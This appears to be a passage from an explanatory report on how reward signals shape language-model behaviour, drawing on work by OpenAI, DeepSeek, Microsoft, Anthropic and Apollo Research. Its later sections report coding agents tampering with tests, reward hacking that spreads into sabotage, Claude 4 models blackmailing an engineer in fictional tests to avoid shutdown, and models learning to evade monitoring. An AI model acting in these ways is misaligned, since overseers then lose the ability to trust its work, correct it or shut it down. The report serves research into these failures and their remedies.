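A year later, OpenAI had better evidence about a less harmful fault. Starting with GPT-5.1, its models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward for ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality, an optional setting that made the model more playful. It produced 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of its mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as ChatGPT produced without it.

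To find the cause, OpenAI compared answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same problem that did not. In 76.2 percent of the datasets it checked, the Nerdy reward tended to score the answers with these words higher, which the company had not intended.

OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy setting was on. But as creature words became more common with the setting on during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion with it off. The company also reused some of its models' answers as training examples, which could have made the words more common still. It retired the setting in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. By then GPT-5.5 was already in training, and it used the words more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never had the Nerdy setting.

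A reward applied only to certain prompts may therefore affect behavior on others, and that behavior can persist after the reward is removed. OpenAI's evidence is stronger here than in the sycophancy case because OpenAI measured the reward's bias directly. The evidence still doesn't show how much of the spread came from the reward itself and how much from the reused answers.

### DeepSeek-R1: preference rewards late and briefly

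The Chinese company DeepSeek kept learned rewards out of most of its reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a first model, R1-Zero, which trained for 10,400 steps on maths, coding and logic problems. Its reward was the sum of two rule-based scores, one for a correct answer and one for using the required format. The developers left out neural reward models because they had found them prone to reward hacking in large-scale training, and because retraining them would have required a lot of computing power and complicated the process.

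R1-Zero reasoned well, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For the next model, R1, the developers added a reward equal to the proportion of words in the target language. In a test on a smaller model, this reward kept the language consistent but slightly lowered performance on a coding benchmark. The developers accepted the loss because people prefer readable answers.

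R1's last stage of reinforcement learning had 1,700 steps, and the developers used preference-based rewards only in the final 400. One reward model scored helpfulness and another scored safety. The helpfulness model learned from 66,000 comparisons made by another language model, DeepSeek-V3, so it reflected human preferences only indirectly. DeepSeek-V3 judged each pair four times, with the answers in random order, and the developers kept only pairs with a clear difference. They also kept the preferred and rejected answers similar in length overall, so that the reward model would not learn to favour long answers.

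The paper writes R1's total reward as a sum, but the main parts apply to different prompts. Rules score the reasoning problems and reward models score general requests, so sounding helpful cannot raise the score of a wrong answer to a maths problem. The two kinds of training can still interfere with each other because they change the same model. In one run with the helpfulness reward, the reward kept rising while the model got worse at Codeforces, a set of programming-contest problems. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) found the same pattern in two other tasks, where training on a reward model alone raised the reward model's score while results on outside benchmarks fell.

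The table shows some of R1's results before and after the last stage. All are percentages except the Codeforces rating.

| Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| ArenaHard (general requests) | 75.6 | 92.3 |
| AIME 2024 (maths) | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| Codeforces rating (coding) | 1,746 | 2,029 |

The model became much better at general requests without getting worse at maths or coding, which is what the developers wanted from a brief use of preference rewards. But the table covers all 1,700 steps, so it doesn't separate the effect of the last 400 from that of the first 1,300. The ArenaHard result also needs some caution because DeepSeek-V3 used that benchmark's prompt format when it judged the comparisons for the reward model, so the benchmark resembles the reward that R1 trained on. The paper doesn't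 compare 400 steps with other numbers of steps.

### Microsoft: priorities instead of sums

Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes three specialist models, one for science and maths, one for coding and tool use, and one for helpfulness and safety. The developers trained a single model on the specialists' answers and finished with a short stage of reinforcement learning.

The helpfulness and safety specialist learned from a reward model fitted to human ratings, from language-model judges and from programmed checks. The developers decided against simply adding these rewards. The rewards have different scales, so the one with the largest values would dominate a sum, and the same reward can vary widely between answers to one prompt but hardly at all for another. The developers also did not want good writing to make up for an unsafe answer, so they used two other rules:

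- *Priority order.* A less important reward counts only if every answer in a group has the same score on the more important one.
- *Gating.* An answer must reach a minimum standard on the more important reward before the others count at all. An unsafe answer gets the lowest possible reward, however well written it is.

Suppose a user asks for an answer of fewer than ten words and the model generates four answers. If one is too long, the priority rule rewards the other three equally, even if one of them is much better written. The reward model's scores count only if all four answers meet the limit or all four break it. HERO, the hybrid method from the previous section, would also use those scores when only some of the answers meet the limit. Microsoft's rule enforces the word limit more strictly but makes less use of what the reward model has learned.

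An audit supports using a safety gate. The reward model gave a score of at least 3, on a scale of 1 to 5, to 87.8 percent of the answers that violated Microsoft AI's safety policy. With a weighted average, such answers could still earn a positive reward. However, the company does not report a training run that compares the gate with a weighted average. The gate also depends heavily on the safety judge, since a good answer that the judge wrongly marks as unsafe gets the lowest reward.

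The developers also used rules to correct a bias in the learned judgements. The language-model judges encouraged longer answers, so the developers worked out an acceptable length range for each prompt and penalised answers outside it. Because the range had a lower limit, the model could not avoid the penalty by making every answer very short.

Separating the rewards did not completely prevent interference between them. In the last stage, which aimed to improve safety and style, the model slowly got worse at complex reasoning unless the developers kept a small share of science, maths and coding problems in the training.

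The programmed rewards also had faults. A monitoring model and human reviewers found that coding agents sometimes looked up existing solutions or interfered with the tests. The developers changed the environments in response, for example by restricting internet access and restoring the original tests before grading. They acknowledge that some kinds of interference remain hard to prevent.

### When flawed task rewards affect other behaviour

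*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, November 2025) describes models trained in coding environments that the company used for its own products. Models that learned to exploit faults in the task rewards also began to misbehave in unrelated situations, for example by sabotaging work or cooperating with malicious users. Further training on human feedback improved their behaviour in chat, but problems remained when they worked as agents, carrying out tasks with software tools.

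Three remedies were effective: preventing the model from exploiting the rewards, making the human-feedback training more varied, and *inoculation prompting*, which means telling the model during training that exploiting the reward is acceptable in that setting. Inoculation prompting leaves the faulty reward in place but makes the model less likely to extend the behaviour to other situations. A team at the UK AI Security Institute then tried to reproduce the effect outside Anthropic. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom) reports some of the same misalignment.

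Anthropic's commercial models had shown a similar contrast between chat and agentic tasks, but apparently for a different reason. In fictional tests, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered whether the company's safety training had rewarded such behaviour, the behaviour had spread from training on other tasks, or the safety training had not covered such situations. They concluded that the lack of coverage was largely responsible, because nearly all the human-feedback data came from ordinary chats in which the model used no tools.

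One reason for this conclusion is that misalignment decreased during later reinforcement learning. If the task rewards had been the main cause, one would expect it to increase. MacDiarmid and colleagues showed that exploiting task rewards can cause broad misbehaviour, but they did not show that it explains every case, so this result does not contradict theirs.

Kutasov and colleagues then tried to close the gap, mostly by training Claude Sonnet 4 on examples. They generated about 10,000 examples of an AI facing temptations similar to those in the tests, and used a language-model judge to keep only examples of good behaviour. This lowered the misalignment rate only from 22 to 15 percent. Choosing examples with the company's preference model, which supplied rewards in human-feedback training, worked even less well. The researchers believe this model could not reliably identify good behaviour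 in these situations.

Examples that also gave ethical reasons for the good behaviour lowered the rate to about 3 percent. A much smaller set of chats, in which the AI advised users about their own ethical dilemmas, worked as well. These chats also led to better results on a broader alignment test, so the improvement was less specific to the original scenarios.

The researchers also changed the environments used for safety training by reinforcement learning. They kept the users' requests the same but varied the instructions and added descriptions of tools that were no help with the requests. This substantially reduced misalignment in agentic tasks, which suggests that the range of situations covered by feedback matters as well as its accuracy.

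Wider coverage may not be enough if a model learns to do whatever it thinks a grader will reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration between OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, tested for this. It used several versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run that aimed to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training.

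They made two copies of each version and trained them on invented documents. One copy's documents said that graders reward a certain coding style and that another authority, such as the company's leadership, prefers the opposite. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. For example, if the first copy used the style in 80 percent of its programs and the second in 30 percent, the 50-point gap would show how strongly the model followed the grader's preference over the other authority's.

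This gap tended to grow over the training run. It stayed small when the documents set two authorities other than graders against each other. The late version's honesty also depended much more on what it believed graders rewarded. To check the method, the researchers tested a model that others had deliberately trained to exploit rewards. On one measure of coding style, its gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the same model without that training.

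The o3 results come from a single training run, and they do not show how mixing task rewards with human feedback would have affected them. But Højmark and colleagues warn that if a model behaves this way, penalising bad behaviour may only teach it what graders reward. It could then behave well only when it expects to be graded.

In a 2026 assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic wrote that its audits before release had not led it to expect misalignment this severe. It said it had renewed its efforts to fix or remove training environments whose rewards encourage misaligned behaviour, but that reducing reward hacking becomes harder as models advance.

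Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* adds that the company paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks while it built a program to monitor them. It designed the program to avoid giving models an incentive to evade monitoring, which the models in Baker and colleagues' work had learned to do. Most of this training has resumed, but some environments remain paused until people can review them.
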